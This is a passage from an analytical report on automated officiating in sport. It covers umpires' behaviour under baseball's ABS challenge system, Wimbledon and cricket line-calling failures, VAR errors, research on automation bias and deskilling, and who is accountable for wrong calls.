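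Lee and colleagues projected umpires' 2015–2025 trends into 2026 and compared the projections with the calls umpires made that year. Umpires' boundary between balls and strikes was closer to the automated ball-strike (ABS) zone than the trend predicted, overall and at every edge except the top. Umpires had also been separating balls from strikes more sharply for years, and that improvement stayed on trend.

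The error rates show the same pattern. They cover only pitches within three inches of an edge, so they are much higher than umpires' error rates on all pitches.

| Type of pitch | Outside the zone, called a strike: 2015–25 | 2026 | Inside the zone, called a ball: 2015–25 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9% | 25.0% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| Sinker | 43.7% | 25.6% | 14.7% | 14.5% |
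| Cutter | 44.1% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 14.8% |
| Slider | 45.1% | 27.8% | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| Curveball | 43.5% | 29.2% | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| Changeup | 40.8% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 18.1% |

Wrongly called strikes fell by a third to a half for every type of pitch, and faster than the earlier trend. Wrongly called balls hardly changed, except on changeups, where they became clearly more common.

Moving the whole boundary inwards also doesn't remove an umpire's habits. Umpires have long been generous to the pitcher when the count is three balls and no strikes (3-0), and strict when it is no balls and two strikes (0-2). In 2026 they were stricter on both counts, which brought their calls closer to the ABS zone at 3-0 but may have taken them further from it at 0-2. However, umpires used to give batters with several All-Star selections a smaller strike zone than other batters, and that gap narrowed.

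### Two changes on the same day

These changes may not all be due to the challenge system, because MLB introduced the new rectangular zone at the same time. The table measures earlier umpires against that zone, which they had not been asked to enforce, so some of their "errors" may have been correct under the old definition. Lee and colleagues adjust their estimates of the boundary for the difference between the definitions, but every umpire got both changes at once, so there is no comparison group.

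The choice of definition can even make umpires look worse. Umpire Scorecards, a site that grades umpires, adopted the ABS zone in 2026 and dropped an allowance for borderline pitches, according to its *Automated Balls and Strikes*. The site estimated that this would add 1.5 wrong calls per 100 pitches, even if umpires called them exactly as before.

Umpires may have begun to change their calls before either reform reached regular-season games. According to a count by the fan site FanSided (2026), strike calls just outside the zone had their largest one-year fall in 2025. The site attributes this to umpires preparing for ABS, but a change in how the league grades umpires, for instance, would explain the figures equally well. If umpires did adjust early, the trend that Lee and colleagues used already includes part of the effect, so their estimate of the effect is slightly too low.

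MLB could have learned more by introducing the new zone a season before the challenges. Other leagues that plan to change both still can.

### After an overturn

Officials in a stadium are overruled in front of the crowd. In the first days of the season, Cincinnati's Eugenio Suárez challenged two called third strikes in a row by umpire C.B. Bucknor and won both times. Jacobs (2026) reports in *MLB's robot-assisted strike zone is exposing umpire errors in real time* that the crowd cheered those challenges more loudly than the home team's two home runs.

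Lee and colleagues compared umpires' calls after ABS overturned a decision with their calls after it confirmed one. After ABS changed a ball to a strike, umpires became more willing to call strikes at that edge of the strike zone for the rest of the game. After it changed a strike to a ball, they seemed to become less willing, but this could be chance. Their calls at the other three edges showed no clear change. Neither effect was detectable by the start of the umpire's next game, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small lasting one.

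This forgetting may be useful. An umpire whose boundary is in exactly the right place, with σ at 0.8, will still call a ball on 35% of pitches half an inch inside the zone. Some of those calls will be overturned, and if he moved his boundary each time, he would keep moving it away from the right place.

If adjustments fade this quickly, individual overturns probably don't explain why the boundary moved for the whole season. Preparation, the prospect of being overruled and other kinds of feedback seem more likely explanations. OutKick's *How Have MLB Umpires Performed In The ABS Era So Far?* quotes a report that umpires can ask the system's operator through an earpiece whether they missed a pitch, even if nobody challenged it. If so, umpires can learn from many more pitches than players challenge.

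### When only one side can object

The season's figures can't show whether umpires wanted to be right or just to avoid being overruled. Their old boundary lay outside the ABS zone, so either motive would have led them to move it inwards.

The motives lead to different calls when only one team can challenge. Suppose the fielding team has used up its challenges and the batting team hasn't. The batter can have a doubtful pitch overturned if the umpire calls it a strike, but nobody can if he calls it a ball. An umpire who wants to be right will ignore this, but one who wants to avoid embarrassment will call a ball.

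According to Almog and colleagues, Michopoulos and colleagues (2026) found in *Avoiding Being Caught* that umpires' thresholds for calling a strike can shift within a game when only one team can still challenge. The definition of the strike zone doesn't change during a game, so it can't be the cause. But a team that has run out of challenges may also differ in other ways, such as being behind.

If the effect is large, a team that runs out of challenges can't correct the umpire's mistakes and may also have more of them made against it. A league could look for this by comparing calls on similar pitches before and after one team runs out. If it found a serious bias, it could give both teams another challenge late in the game, or stop telling the umpire how many each team has left. Hiding the number would be difficult, since he announces the result of every challenge.

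### Does a safety net make officials careless?

Keith Hackett, a former Premier League referee who later ran the organisation in charge of England's professional referees, thinks VAR has led to "lazy refereeing". He told Hindustan Times that a referee now hesitates over a clear penalty because he expects the VAR to correct him, while the VAR assumes the referee saw something the cameras missed, so neither takes responsibility. He repeats a rugby referee's comparison to a tightrope walker who stops concentrating on every step once somebody puts up a net.

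If this happened in tennis, officials should have made more initial mistakes once players could challenge, but they don't seem to have. The best estimate is that their error rate fell slightly, and it is unlikely to have risen by more than about half a percentage point. In rallies, where balls travel more slowly than on serves and extra attention might help more, the estimated error rate fell by 2.3 percentage points.

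Serves that landed within 20 mm of the line are the exception. Officials got 7.3 percentage points more of these wrong with challenges than without. It seems more likely that they leaned too far towards calling these serves "in" than that they became careless. Careless officials should also do worse on slightly easier serves, but officials made fewer mistakes on those landing 20 to 100 mm from the line.

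Baseball provides a more direct test, because an umpire who pays less attention should draw a less sharp line between balls and strikes. The sharpness of that line stayed on trend in 2026, so there is no sign of reduced attention here either. Cameras can also make officials more careful even when the cameras aren't used to correct calls. Lee and colleagues cite research by John Charles Bradbury, who found some evidence that baseball umpires shirked less when monitored by QuesTec, an earlier system.

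The evidence from neither sport fully answers Hackett, because video review in football corrects a much larger share of errors. Tennis challenges corrected only 28% of officials' mistakes on close calls, so an official who relaxed would have seen most of his errors stand. In the international comparison of decisions before and after the VAR intervened, reviews removed nearly four-fifths of the errors. A football referee therefore has more reason to rely on the system.

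The same figures suggest that carelessness would do less harm to the decisions that VAR covers than it would in tennis. Review in tennis leaves 72% of initial mistakes in place, so its benefit would be gone if officials' error rate rose from 13.9% to 19.2%. In football, the referee's error rate on the reviewed decisions could rise from 7.9% to about 37% before the final decisions were worse than they would be without VAR, provided that VARs still caught the same share of mistakes. The more realistic danger is that a referee who concentrates less on penalties also concentrates less on ordinary midfield fouls, which nobody reviews.

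Hackett's own evidence is weak. The Premier League's panel found six errors by on-field referees in one round of matches this season, which equalled the record, but some round has to have the most errors. He also cites a match between Liverpool and Arsenal in which officials spent four minutes on a review and gave offside when, in his view, they should have given a penalty. If he is right, they misread the law, but that doesn't show they weren't trying. The second half of his theory has better support. When Arsenal's Viktor Gyökeres handled the ball against Manchester City, the referee was unsure what he had seen, and the VAR backed his call anyway.

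Existing studies of VAR don't settle whether referees make different initial decisions once they can be overruled. Lee and colleagues mention several which found that referees' bias towards home teams shrank but didn't disappear. The bias could have shrunk because referees changed or because VARs corrected them. The international comparison looked only at matches that had VAR, so it can't show whether referees were better without it. A proper test would have one panel grade referees' initial decisions from seasons before and after VAR arrived, using the same camera angles and without knowing which season each clip came from. A league with old footage could do this fairly cheaply.

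### Call first, and make both mistakes equally easy to fix

In both tennis and baseball, officials made the initial call before they saw the machine's reading. This order is worth keeping wherever there is time, because the official's call then adds information to the machine's reading, and he keeps practising a skill he may need if the machine fails. The league also gets a record of what he would have decided, which it needs to detect the changes described here. Showing him the readings afterwards for all close calls, not just those players challenged, would give him a fairer picture of his mistakes.

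The second choice is what happens after a call is overturned. Baseball handles this well for balls and strikes. The batter hasn't swung, so correcting the call in either direction usually just changes the count. Tennis could make corrections simpler by always replaying the point after an overturned "out" call. The umpire would have nothing left to judge, but a player who had hit a clear winner would have to win the point again. That seems too great a drawback just to make officials' jobs easier, unless a league finds that they are avoiding many correct "out" calls.

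In football, no review can restart an attack that a wrong whistle has stopped, so an assistant referee can keep the flag down on a close offside until the attack is over. Officials can still cancel a goal if one is scored. But players then keep running, and sometimes get hurt, in play that won't count. If the league can't make both kinds of mistake equally easy to fix, it should decide which way it wants officials to lean, tell them, and track the two kinds separately, because a shift between them may not show in the overall error rate. In tennis, that rate barely moved while mistaken "in" calls on balls that landed just outside the line rose by about a third.

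## Keep a person able to notice and act when the machine fails

If the cameras fail during a baseball game, officials can use the call the umpire has already made. A chair umpire at Wimbledon usually has no such call to fall back on, because there are no line judges. Somebody has to notice the failure and then decide the point from what people saw. Both steps went badly on Centre Court on 6 July 2025, in the fourth-round match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova of Russia and Sonay Kartal of Britain.

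Hawk-Eye's operators shut the tracking down between matches. During the first set of a Wimbledon match, someone switched it off by mistake over part of the server's side of the court, and it stayed off for one game. The system missed three calls there, according to the club's statements in Sky Sports' *Wimbledon officials apologise to players after line-calling technology turned off* (2025). The chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, made the first two calls himself.

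On the third, Pavlyuchenkova was one point from a 5–4 lead when Kartal hit a backhand well past the baseline. Pavlyuchenkova paused, waiting for a call. Helwerth stopped play, and an automated voice then said "stop, stop", according to *Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova says she 'gets Jelena Ostapenko's point'* (2025). After a long phone call to the review officials, he had the point replayed. She lost the point and then the game, but won the match.

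### What the umpire saw, knew and could do

Pavlyuchenkova said Helwerth told her afterwards that he had seen that the ball was out. The club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, assumed he hadn't seen it properly. He may have thought it was out without being sure enough to say so.

Nobody had told Helwerth that the tracking was off. Bolton said the review official and the Hawk-Eye official should both have told him (Fendrich, 2025, *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system*). Helwerth did have a clue, since he had just ruled two balls out after the system missed them. It isn't clear why two missed calls in one game didn't make anybody check.

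Bolton also said he could have ruled on the third ball, as he had on the other two. But the 2025 Grand Slam rulebook had no rule on when a chair umpire could overrule the technology. The ATP, which runs the men's tour, had added one to its own rules after two matches in 2024 in which a working system missed an "out" earlier in the rally.

The ITF's *Grand Slam Rulebook 2026* (2026) tells the chair umpire to decide all questions of fact, but its detailed test for overruling a call applies to calls by line umpires. The chair umpire must be sure "beyond any reasonable doubt" and must overrule almost at once. To change a "good" call to "out", the chair umpire must have seen a gap between the ball and the line.

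That test makes sense when it protects another official's call. With the tracking off, there was no call to protect, so Helwerth had good reason to choose the more likely answer. As an example with invented numbers, if the server wins 60% of points and losing this one would bring the game to deuce, the server would win the game about 88% of the time if they replayed the point.

If the ball was out, Pavlyuchenkova deserved the game, and a replay cuts her chance of winning it from 100% to 88%. If it was in, a replay is fair, and wrongly awarding her the point raises her chance from 88% to 100%. Either mistake shifts her chance by 12 percentage points, so the umpire should award the point whenever he thinks the ball was more likely out than in. If Kartal's shot was in and had put her ahead in the rally, a wrong award would be somewhat worse and the umpire would need to be surer, but a ball that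 landed well long would still easily justify awarding the point.

Kartal thought a replay was the fairest solution. It looks neutral, which matters when one player is at home and the other is accusing the umpire of bias. But if the ball was out, a replay could hurt only the player who should have won the point.

### What removing the off switch prevents

The club responded by removing the operators' ability to switch off the tracking manually, and said that the error "cannot now be repeated". That is probably true of this particular error. Removing the control is better than telling operators to be careful, because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

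It doesn't deal with other failures. Two days later, in a quarter-final between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov, the system called "fault" on a fourth-set shot that had landed in, although nobody had switched anything off (RNZ, 2025). The umpire had that point replayed too. The club said the system hadn't recognised the start of the point because Fritz had begun to serve while a ball kid was still crossing the net.

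A camera can still lose power, players can block its view, and a loudspeaker can fail to play a correct call. The review official can still notice a fault and not pass it on. Removing the switch may also have a drawback, because if a system keeps making false calls, somebody should be able to silence it in the middle of a match. The chair umpire could have that power, since he would at least know that he had turned the system off.

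Line-calling systems announce only balls that are out, so silence normally means that the ball was in, but it can also mean that the system isn't working. For 2026, Wimbledon added "out" and "fault" signs to its scoreboards after feedback on the first year, according to Associated Press' *Wimbledon introduces video review on six courts for this year's tournament* (2026). The signs help a player who didn't hear the voice, but a blank scoreboard is as ambiguous as silence. A separate light that stays on only while the tracking works would remove the ambiguity.

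Players can't formally question a missing call either, because they aren't allowed to challenge electronic line calls.

### A wrong microphone and seven blocked cameras

In the Ashes Test in Adelaide in December 2025, the machine produced evidence that didn't make sense. Australia's Alex Carey had made 72 runs when England appealed for a catch behind the wicket, claiming the ball had brushed his bat. The umpire ruled him not out, and England asked for a review.

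Cricket uses a system called Snicko for these decisions. It shows sound from microphones in the stumps as a moving line beside the video, so that a touch appears as a spike when the ball passes the bat. The third umpire saw a clear spike, but it came several frames before the ball reached the bat. He therefore had no conclusive evidence of a touch, and the not-out decision stood.

Carey said after play that he thought he had hit the ball. BBG Sports, which supplies Snicko, concluded that its operator must have selected the wrong stump microphone, and took responsibility. The officials restored England's lost review, but the 34 runs Carey added before he was out for 106 still counted.

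The fallback rule worked as intended, since the initial call stands when the evidence is inconclusive. But the loud noise with no visible cause was a strong sign to the third umpire that the equipment was at fault. A better rule would have required him to ask the operator to check the microphone and the timing before treating the evidence as inconclusive. That would have taken about a minute, and the recording from the other microphone might have settled the question.

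In June 2020, in the first Premier League match after the pandemic break, Aston Villa's goalkeeper, Ørjan Nyland, caught a Sheffield United free kick and carried the ball over his own goal line. Goal-line technology is supposed to make the referee's watch buzz within a second of a goal, but it didn't. Although officials had a picture showing the ball over the line, the referee let play continue, and the match finished 0–0.

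Hawk-Eye apologised and explained that the goalkeeper, a defender and the goalpost had blocked all seven cameras around that goal. It said it hadn't seen this much obstruction in more than 9,000 matches. Television replays showed the ball over the line. The VAR was allowed to check but didn't step in. The referees' organisation said this was because the officials on the field had received no signal and the situation was unique.

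A record of 9,000 matches is a good reason to trust a silent watch in general, but not when the cameras are blocked and the goalkeeper is standing in the net with the ball. The VAR's failure to intervene looks like automation bias, although he may also have been unsure of his authority. A written rule could have made clear that the absence of a signal is not a decision, and that he should check the goal line whenever players appeal. He would have had to check before the next restart, because VAR can't change a call like this afterward.

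Simple systems sometimes have clearer rules. The Swedish Tennis Association's *Procedures ELC Lite systems* (2023) covers cheap line-calling equipment at matches where players call their own lines. If the display can't show the result of a challenge, the opponent's original call stands. That call may be wrong, but play can continue without anyone phoning for a decision. Wimbledon couldn't simply copy this rule, because the rule requires a person to have made a call first.

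### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

Most of the research on this problem comes from aviation and industrial control. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the existing experiments and concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't remove it.

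In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system dealt with faults in the engine readings. The volunteers noticed about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept switching between high and low. They noticed many more of the missed faults when watching the system was their only task.

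A chair umpire has to keep track of many things at once, including the score, the serve clock, the crowd and the players' behaviour. A review official has fewer distractions, and the 2026 rulebook bans personal phones, messages and the internet from the review booth. But machine failures are still rare, and people are bad at spotting rare events.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* that people miss more targets when targets are rare. They asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Line-calling systems usually fail on fewer than one call in 100, so a review official may work for years without seeing a serious failure.

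A missed fault doesn't prove that somebody was complacent, though. The psychologist Neville Moray argued that a person who divides attention sensibly among several instruments will sometimes be looking at the wrong one when a fault occurs. Better experiments record what people check as well as what they miss.

In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants run a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults, and recorded which readings each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis. Participants checked too little. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training checked more, but still not everything they should have. The sample is small, but the result suggests that practising with a machine that fails may work better than being told it can fail.

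Newer medical experiments suggest that expertise only partly protects against automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced group got 20% right and the most experienced group got 46% right.

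Explaining a machine's answer may not help people notice when it is wrong. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and others in which explanations made people more willing to accept AI recommendations, whether or not they were correct. They also cite Buçinca and others, who reduced overreliance by making people think about the problem for themselves. This is another reason to have officials make their own call before seeing the machine's, wherever there is time.

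### What happens to a skill that people stop using

A person who notices the failure still has to be able to make a decent call, and technology doesn't necessarily weaken that skill. Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone (2024), in *The psychophysics of home plate umpire calls*, analysed 3,001,019 ball-strike calls by 121 umpires and found that monitoring, training and feedback improved the umpires' skill over time. Those umpires called every pitch themselves, as umpires still do under the challenge system, and learned from camera data only afterwards how accurate they had been.

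In cricket, a delivery is a no-ball if the bowler doesn't land with some part of the front foot behind a line. The umpire on the field used to watch for this on every delivery. Once replays became available, the third umpire checked the foot whenever a wicket fell, because most dismissals don't count off a no-ball. The umpire on the field was still responsible for calling no-balls on other deliveries.

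This gave the umpire a reason not to call close no-balls. If he called one wrongly, the bowler lost any wicket from that delivery and nobody could restore it, but if he missed one and a wicket fell, officials would catch it on replay. In two sessions of the Brisbane Test between Australia and Pakistan in November 2019, the broadcaster Channel Seven counted 21 no-balls that the umpires missed.

The International Cricket Council then tried having the third umpire check every delivery. In 12 matches, he called 13 no-balls in 4,717 deliveries, or about one in 363, and the council judged all the decisions to be accurate. It later used the method more widely.

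The equipment for checking no-balls broke down before the Ashes Test in Brisbane in December 2021, so the match went back to the old arrangement. England's Ben Stokes bowled David Warner early in his first spell, but the replay showed a no-ball. The three deliveries before it had also been no-balls, and nobody had called them. Channel Seven counted 14 no-balls by Stokes in that session, and officials called two of them.

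The evidence doesn't establish that umpires had lost the skill. Broadcasters picked out striking cases, there is no comparable count from before replays, and the 2019 misses came while umpires still had the job. The fault may lie in attention more than eyesight, because an umpire who watches the foot has about half a second to look up and judge a fast ball at the other end. The 2021 match does show that people won't necessarily perform a duty well when it is given back to them on the morning of a match.

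The most direct evidence that using a machine can make people perform worse without it comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors in Poland who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). Their clinics had introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it.

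The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the doctors started using AI with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. Allowing for chance, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. When the doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in about 25% of patients, according to HealthDay's *Gut Docs Lose Their Edge Leaning On AI Assistance For Colonoscopy*.

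Nobody assigned the doctors at random to use AI, so something else may have changed. For example, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. That would fit the 25% figure, which is below the earlier rate even though the doctors had AI's help. The figure would also fit if the doctors had begun to search less thoroughly in every examination. According to the figures in Awesome Capital (2025), the gap between 28% and 25% could also be chance.

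Three months also seems a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose their skill. The researchers suggested that regular AI use may leave doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. The remedy depends on the cause, because effort can return as soon as a doctor knows the AI is off, while a lost skill needs retraining. A follow-up study could test which explanation is right by removing the AI for several weeks and measuring how quickly detection recovers.

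The study must be weighed against much larger evidence that the AI helps while it is on. The American College of Gastroenterology (2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not. Yuichi Mori, the Polish study's senior researcher, wondered whether the doctors working without AI in such trials were working as they would have before they ever used it. In his own data, the detection rate with AI was three percentage points higher than the same doctors' rate without it after its introduction, but three points lower than the rate before its introduction.

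The six-point figure doesn't apply to sports officials, because searching a bowel for several minutes is a different task from seeing where a ball lands. But the doctors in Poland still got some practice, whereas a tennis official who works only with electronic line calling may go a whole season with hardly any.

New officials may never acquire the skill. Natali (2025) reviews this risk in medicine, along with the loss of existing skills. Kevin Crowston, who studies how software developers learn, told Scientific American that people who work with AI are "basically borrowing skills" that they aren't developing. Many chair umpires started out as line judges. Wimbledon replaced about 300 line judges and kept about 80 former line judges as court assistants, who don't make calls, according to Armstrong (2025).

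### A procedure for the next failure

After her match, Pavlyuchenkova said that umpires need a clear plan for a system failure because they seem "a little bit lost". Tennis could adopt a plan with a display showing whether the system is working, a named person who can stop play, a rule for points the failure has already affected, and regular practice without the machine.

The status display should show the chair umpire, the review official and the players whether tracking is working on each part of the court. The system follows the ball throughout a rally, so software can raise an alarm when the ball should be in view and no camera has found it. Research on monitoring supports leaving the detection of failures to an alarm, since people are poor at watching for rare faults, but there doesn't seem to be a published trial in sport.

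The alarm must not go off too often. Suppose a serious failure happens once in 500 matches and a false alarm once in ten. There would be 50 false alarms for every real one, and officials would soon learn to ignore the light. A brief gap in tracking could therefore turn the light amber without stopping play, and only a longer gap would turn it red.

When the light turns red, the review official should be able to stop play directly. The 2026 rulebook requires that official to monitor the system and immediately tell the chair umpire and tournament referee about a malfunction. Bolton's account suggests that somebody had much the same duty in 2025 and didn't perform it, so writing the duty down isn't enough.

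The rulebook also has the review official test the radio and view a sample review during the warm-up. Those checks would not have caught a system that somebody switched off mid-set. A tournament could run unannounced drills on practice courts, switching off part of the tracking and timing how long the chair umpire takes to notice. The experiment by Bahner and colleagues gives this some support, because encountering failures in training made people check more. Drills might also make it more normal to admit a fault. People can't be counted on to do that, as *Robot ump, human error and a hot mic* (Bulley, 2024) describes an attempted cover-up in Korean baseball.

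Tennis's general rules sensibly let finished points stand when officials discover an error. Undoing a whole game would be unfair to a player who had won points that nobody disputed. For the point in progress, the chair umpire should make the call if he saw the ball well enough to think one answer more likely. If he didn't, the review official could watch ordinary video for up to 30 seconds, and they would replay the point only if that didn't help.

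Wimbledon already has video review on six courts, and such footage would easily have shown that Kartal's shot was long, though it wouldn't settle a call on a ball 2 mm from the line. Nobody seems to have compared this order of steps with an automatic replay, so the case for it rests on the arithmetic above. In sports where an official calls first, the simpler Swedish rule will usually be enough, provided someone checks the equipment when the evidence looks odd.

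Practice matters most for rallies. Martin, a researcher on the tennis challenge study, says in Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* that on a serve the official knows roughly when and where the ball will land. In a rally the ball could land near any line, and a chair umpire standing in for the machine has to watch them all. Omer Ahmad of University College London, who wrote an editorial on the Polish study, recommended regular sessions without AI to maintain doctors' skills. Chair umpires could do the same by calling practice matches with the automated calls muted while the tracking system records the correct ones.

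That recommendation is reasonable, but the colonoscopy study measured a decline in skill and didn't test a way to prevent it. Tennis could run such a test by giving half its umpires monthly practice sessions and comparing the two groups after a year. If umpires who practiced were still right on 92% of close balls and the others had fallen to 86%, a tournament would need about 420 close calls from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 25 close calls a match, that is about 17 matches per group. The actual number would be somewhat higher because calls by the same umpire tend to resemble each other.

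## Settle who answers for a wrong call

Accountability for a wrong call can refer to who had the authority to decide, who must give reasons, who is sanctioned, or who repairs the harm. A league can provide one of these without the others. In September 2026, Manchester City beat Manchester United 1–0 with a goal that stood because of a VAR intervention. Ten days later, the league confirmed that its grading panel considered the intervention wrong because a City player had interfered from an offside position. The goal still counted, but United were given reasons. Howard Webb, the head of refereeing, said his organisation had shown the club the audio and video, according to Sports Illustrated's *Why Man Utd Winning Leny Yoro Red Card Appeal Is Bittersweet*.

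An invented tennis case shows how a tournament could divide the four. A technician replaces a camera overnight, and in the morning the system's operator skips the calibration check because play is about to start. In the second set, the system calls "out" on a ball that landed 4 cm in. A warning has been on the review official's screen for ten minutes, but he hasn't mentioned it. The chair umpire thinks the ball was in, but the rules don't let her overrule the system.

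| | Authority | Reasons | Sanction | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official (chair umpire) | Can stop play and replay a point if she learns of a fault | Tells the players what she knows | None | Replays the point if she hears in time |
| Reviewer (review official) | Can report the warning | Explains why he kept quiet | Retraining, or fewer matches if he does it again | Alerts the umpire before the next point |
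| System operator | Declares the system fit for play | Explains the skipped check | Depends on who set the timetable | Recalibrates and rechecks the day's calls |
| Supplier | Designs the software and its alarms | Publishes a technical account | Penalty under its contract | Makes the system refuse to start without the check |
| League (here, the tournament) | Chooses the system, the rules and the timetable | Explains the error in public | Governing body restricts its use of the system | Changes the rules and compensates the player where it can |

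The player will probably shout at the chair umpire, but she faces no sanction because she couldn't have changed the call. If the tournament gave the operator 20 minutes for a check that takes 40, it deserves most of the blame for his shortcut. But a sanction against the tournament is the hardest to enforce, because the tournament wrote the rules, hired the supplier and will probably run the investigation.

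### A false account in Korea

In Korean baseball, where ABS makes all the ball-strike calls, the plate umpire hears each ruling through an earpiece and announces it. On 14 April 2024, in the league's first season with the system, Lee Jae-hak of the NC Dinos was pitching against the Samsung Lions and threw a pitch over the outer part of the plate. ABS ruled it a strike, but the plate umpire, Moon Seong-hoon, called it a ball, according to The Korea Times (2024).

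The Dinos had a league tablet that showed the system's rulings after a delay of a few seconds, and their manager, Kang In-kwon, objected late. While the umpires discussed it, a broadcast microphone picked up the crew chief, Lee Min-ho, telling Moon that he had clearly heard a ball. "This is the only way out for us," he added, as quoted in *KBO umps caught on mic conspiring to cover up missed call* (2024). The umpires then claimed that the system had called a ball and dismissed the objection as too late. Viewers at home had heard the conversation, but people in the stadium hadn't. The game went on, and Samsung won 12–5.

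The next day, the league took Lee, Moon and a third umpire, Chu Pyung-ho, off its games. On 19 April it fired Lee and suspended Moon and Chu for three months without pay. Firing Lee was its strongest action ever against an umpire, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Highest Level of Disciplinary Action in History*. Bulley reports that the league also let the ABS official at each game step in if there was confusion about a ruling sent to the umpire's earpiece, and promised all ten clubs new devices.

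The sanctions and the equipment dealt with separate faults. Missing a word in an earpiece is an ordinary mistake, and the league had made it hard to correct by expecting a team with a slow tablet to object promptly. The false account was a choice, and if nobody had overheard it, the league might have looked for a fault in ABS that didn't exist.

### "Check complete"

On 30 September 2023, Luis Díaz scored for Liverpool at Tottenham, but the on-field officials disallowed the goal for offside. The VAR, Darren England, chose the right frame and placed a line correctly on a defender's foot, and the image showed that Díaz was clearly onside. But England had lost track of the initial call and thought the referee, Simon Hooper, had given the goal. He told Hooper "check complete", and play restarted with a free kick to Tottenham.

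PGMOL, which then ran English professional refereeing, released the audio three days later. ITV's *VAR audio shows where Liverpool offside decision goes wrong* (2023) reproduces the transcript. Near the start, an assistant referee says they are "coming back for the offside", so England had a chance to hear the initial call. Seconds after the restart, the replay operator pointed out that the call had been offside. He was the only person to spot the mistake immediately and urge the officials to stop the game, according to Sky Sports' *Listen VAR audio released from disallowed Liverpool goal*. The assistant VAR, Dan Cook, then queried the outcome too. England and Cook decided that the rules didn't let them intervene once play had restarted, and nobody told Hooper during the match.

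Neither England nor Hooper had full responsibility for the decision. England knew that Díaz was onside but thought Hooper had given the goal, so he said "check complete" to confirm it. Hooper had ruled Díaz offside and took the words as confirmation of that. Hooper formally had the final say, but he couldn't have discovered the mistake from those two words. The replay operator knew that Díaz was onside and that Hooper had ruled him offside, but had no power to change the decision.

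Liverpool lost 2–1 to an own goal in injury time. PGMOL admitted the error to the club right after the match, removed England and Cook from their remaining fixtures that round, and left them out of the next. The Premier League's *PGMOL release VAR audio from Spurs v Liverpool* reports that PGMOL also promised clearer wording between the VAR and the referee, and said that a VAR would now confirm the outcome with the assistant before announcing it.

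The change of procedure probably matters more than the missed fixtures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any VAR loses track of the initial call once in 5,000 checks, and that the league makes 3,000 checks a season. The league should expect about three such mistakes every five seasons, whoever is on duty. If the VAR has to state the final decision ("onside, award the goal") and the referee has to repeat it, and this catches nine in ten mistakes, the league should expect about one every 17 seasons.

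### The panel that grades referees

The Premier League's Key Match Incidents Panel, which produced the verdicts on this season's disputed penalties, has judged officials' decisions since 2022–23. Three of its five members are former players or coaches, one represents the league and one represents Pro Ref. The league and Pro Ref agree on a list of incidents for the panel, including goals, penalties and red cards. Members receive clips in advance, watch them again together, discuss them and vote, according to the Premier League.

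As with the Sunderland penalty, they vote separately on the referee's call and on the VAR's response. The two verdicts can also differ when the footage is poor. Gulf News' *Premier League refereeing errors reach joint-record high after controversial decisions* reports that in November 2026 they voted 3–2 that an Everton goal shouldn't have stood, because the ball had probably hit Thierno Barry's hand. But all five supported the VAR because the pictures weren't conclusive.

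The panel counted 38 VAR errors in 2022–23, 31 in 2023–24, 18 in 2024–25 and 25 in 2025–26, according to a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline. It reviewed 223 incidents in the first ten rounds of this season. It judged 85% of the on-field calls correct, and 97% after taking VAR into account, according to Goal's *Panel KMI putuskan Arsenal keliru tak diberi penalti melawan Hull*.

The 97% probably isn't the share of final decisions that were right. If it were, only about seven wrong decisions would have stood in ten rounds, but the panel found six in the tenth round alone. Sports Illustrated's *2026–27 Premier League Table Without VAR Errors* reproduces a count of 19 wrong decisions by that stage, with the VAR also at fault in only five. If all 19 were among the 223 incidents, about 91% of final decisions were right. The 97% would make sense if it counted a referee's mistake as correct whenever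 the VAR was right to leave it alone.

The panel's findings can't change a result, a card or a suspension. They give Pro Ref feedback for its referees. Head Topics' *Premier League KMI Panel logs joint-record six on-field errors in one weekend*, an automated summary of a BBC report, says that the findings also feed a merit table for bonuses apparently worth up to half of a referee's salary. If so, Pro Ref's vote and its role in choosing the incidents matter, because the panel can't count an error that isn't on its list. The three former players and coaches can outvote the other two members, but they can't add a case on their own.

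### Two unanimous verdicts on one red card

In the eighth minute of Manchester United's match at Liverpool on 22 November 2026, United's Leny Yoro brought down Alexander Isak just outside the penalty area. The referee, Sam Barrott, sent Yoro off for denying an obvious goalscoring opportunity, and the VAR, John Brooks, didn't intervene. Liverpool scored from the free kick and won 4–0.

United appealed to the Football Association (FA), whose disciplinary cases go to an independent commission. Under The FA's *Wrongful Dismissal Guidelines 2025-26*, the club must prove, using only written and video evidence, that the referee made an obvious error. Two days after the match, the commission cancelled Yoro's one-match suspension. Goal's *'Obvious error'* reports that the commission's three members agreed that Isak's heavy touch had lost him the ball and that the goalkeeper would have reached it first.

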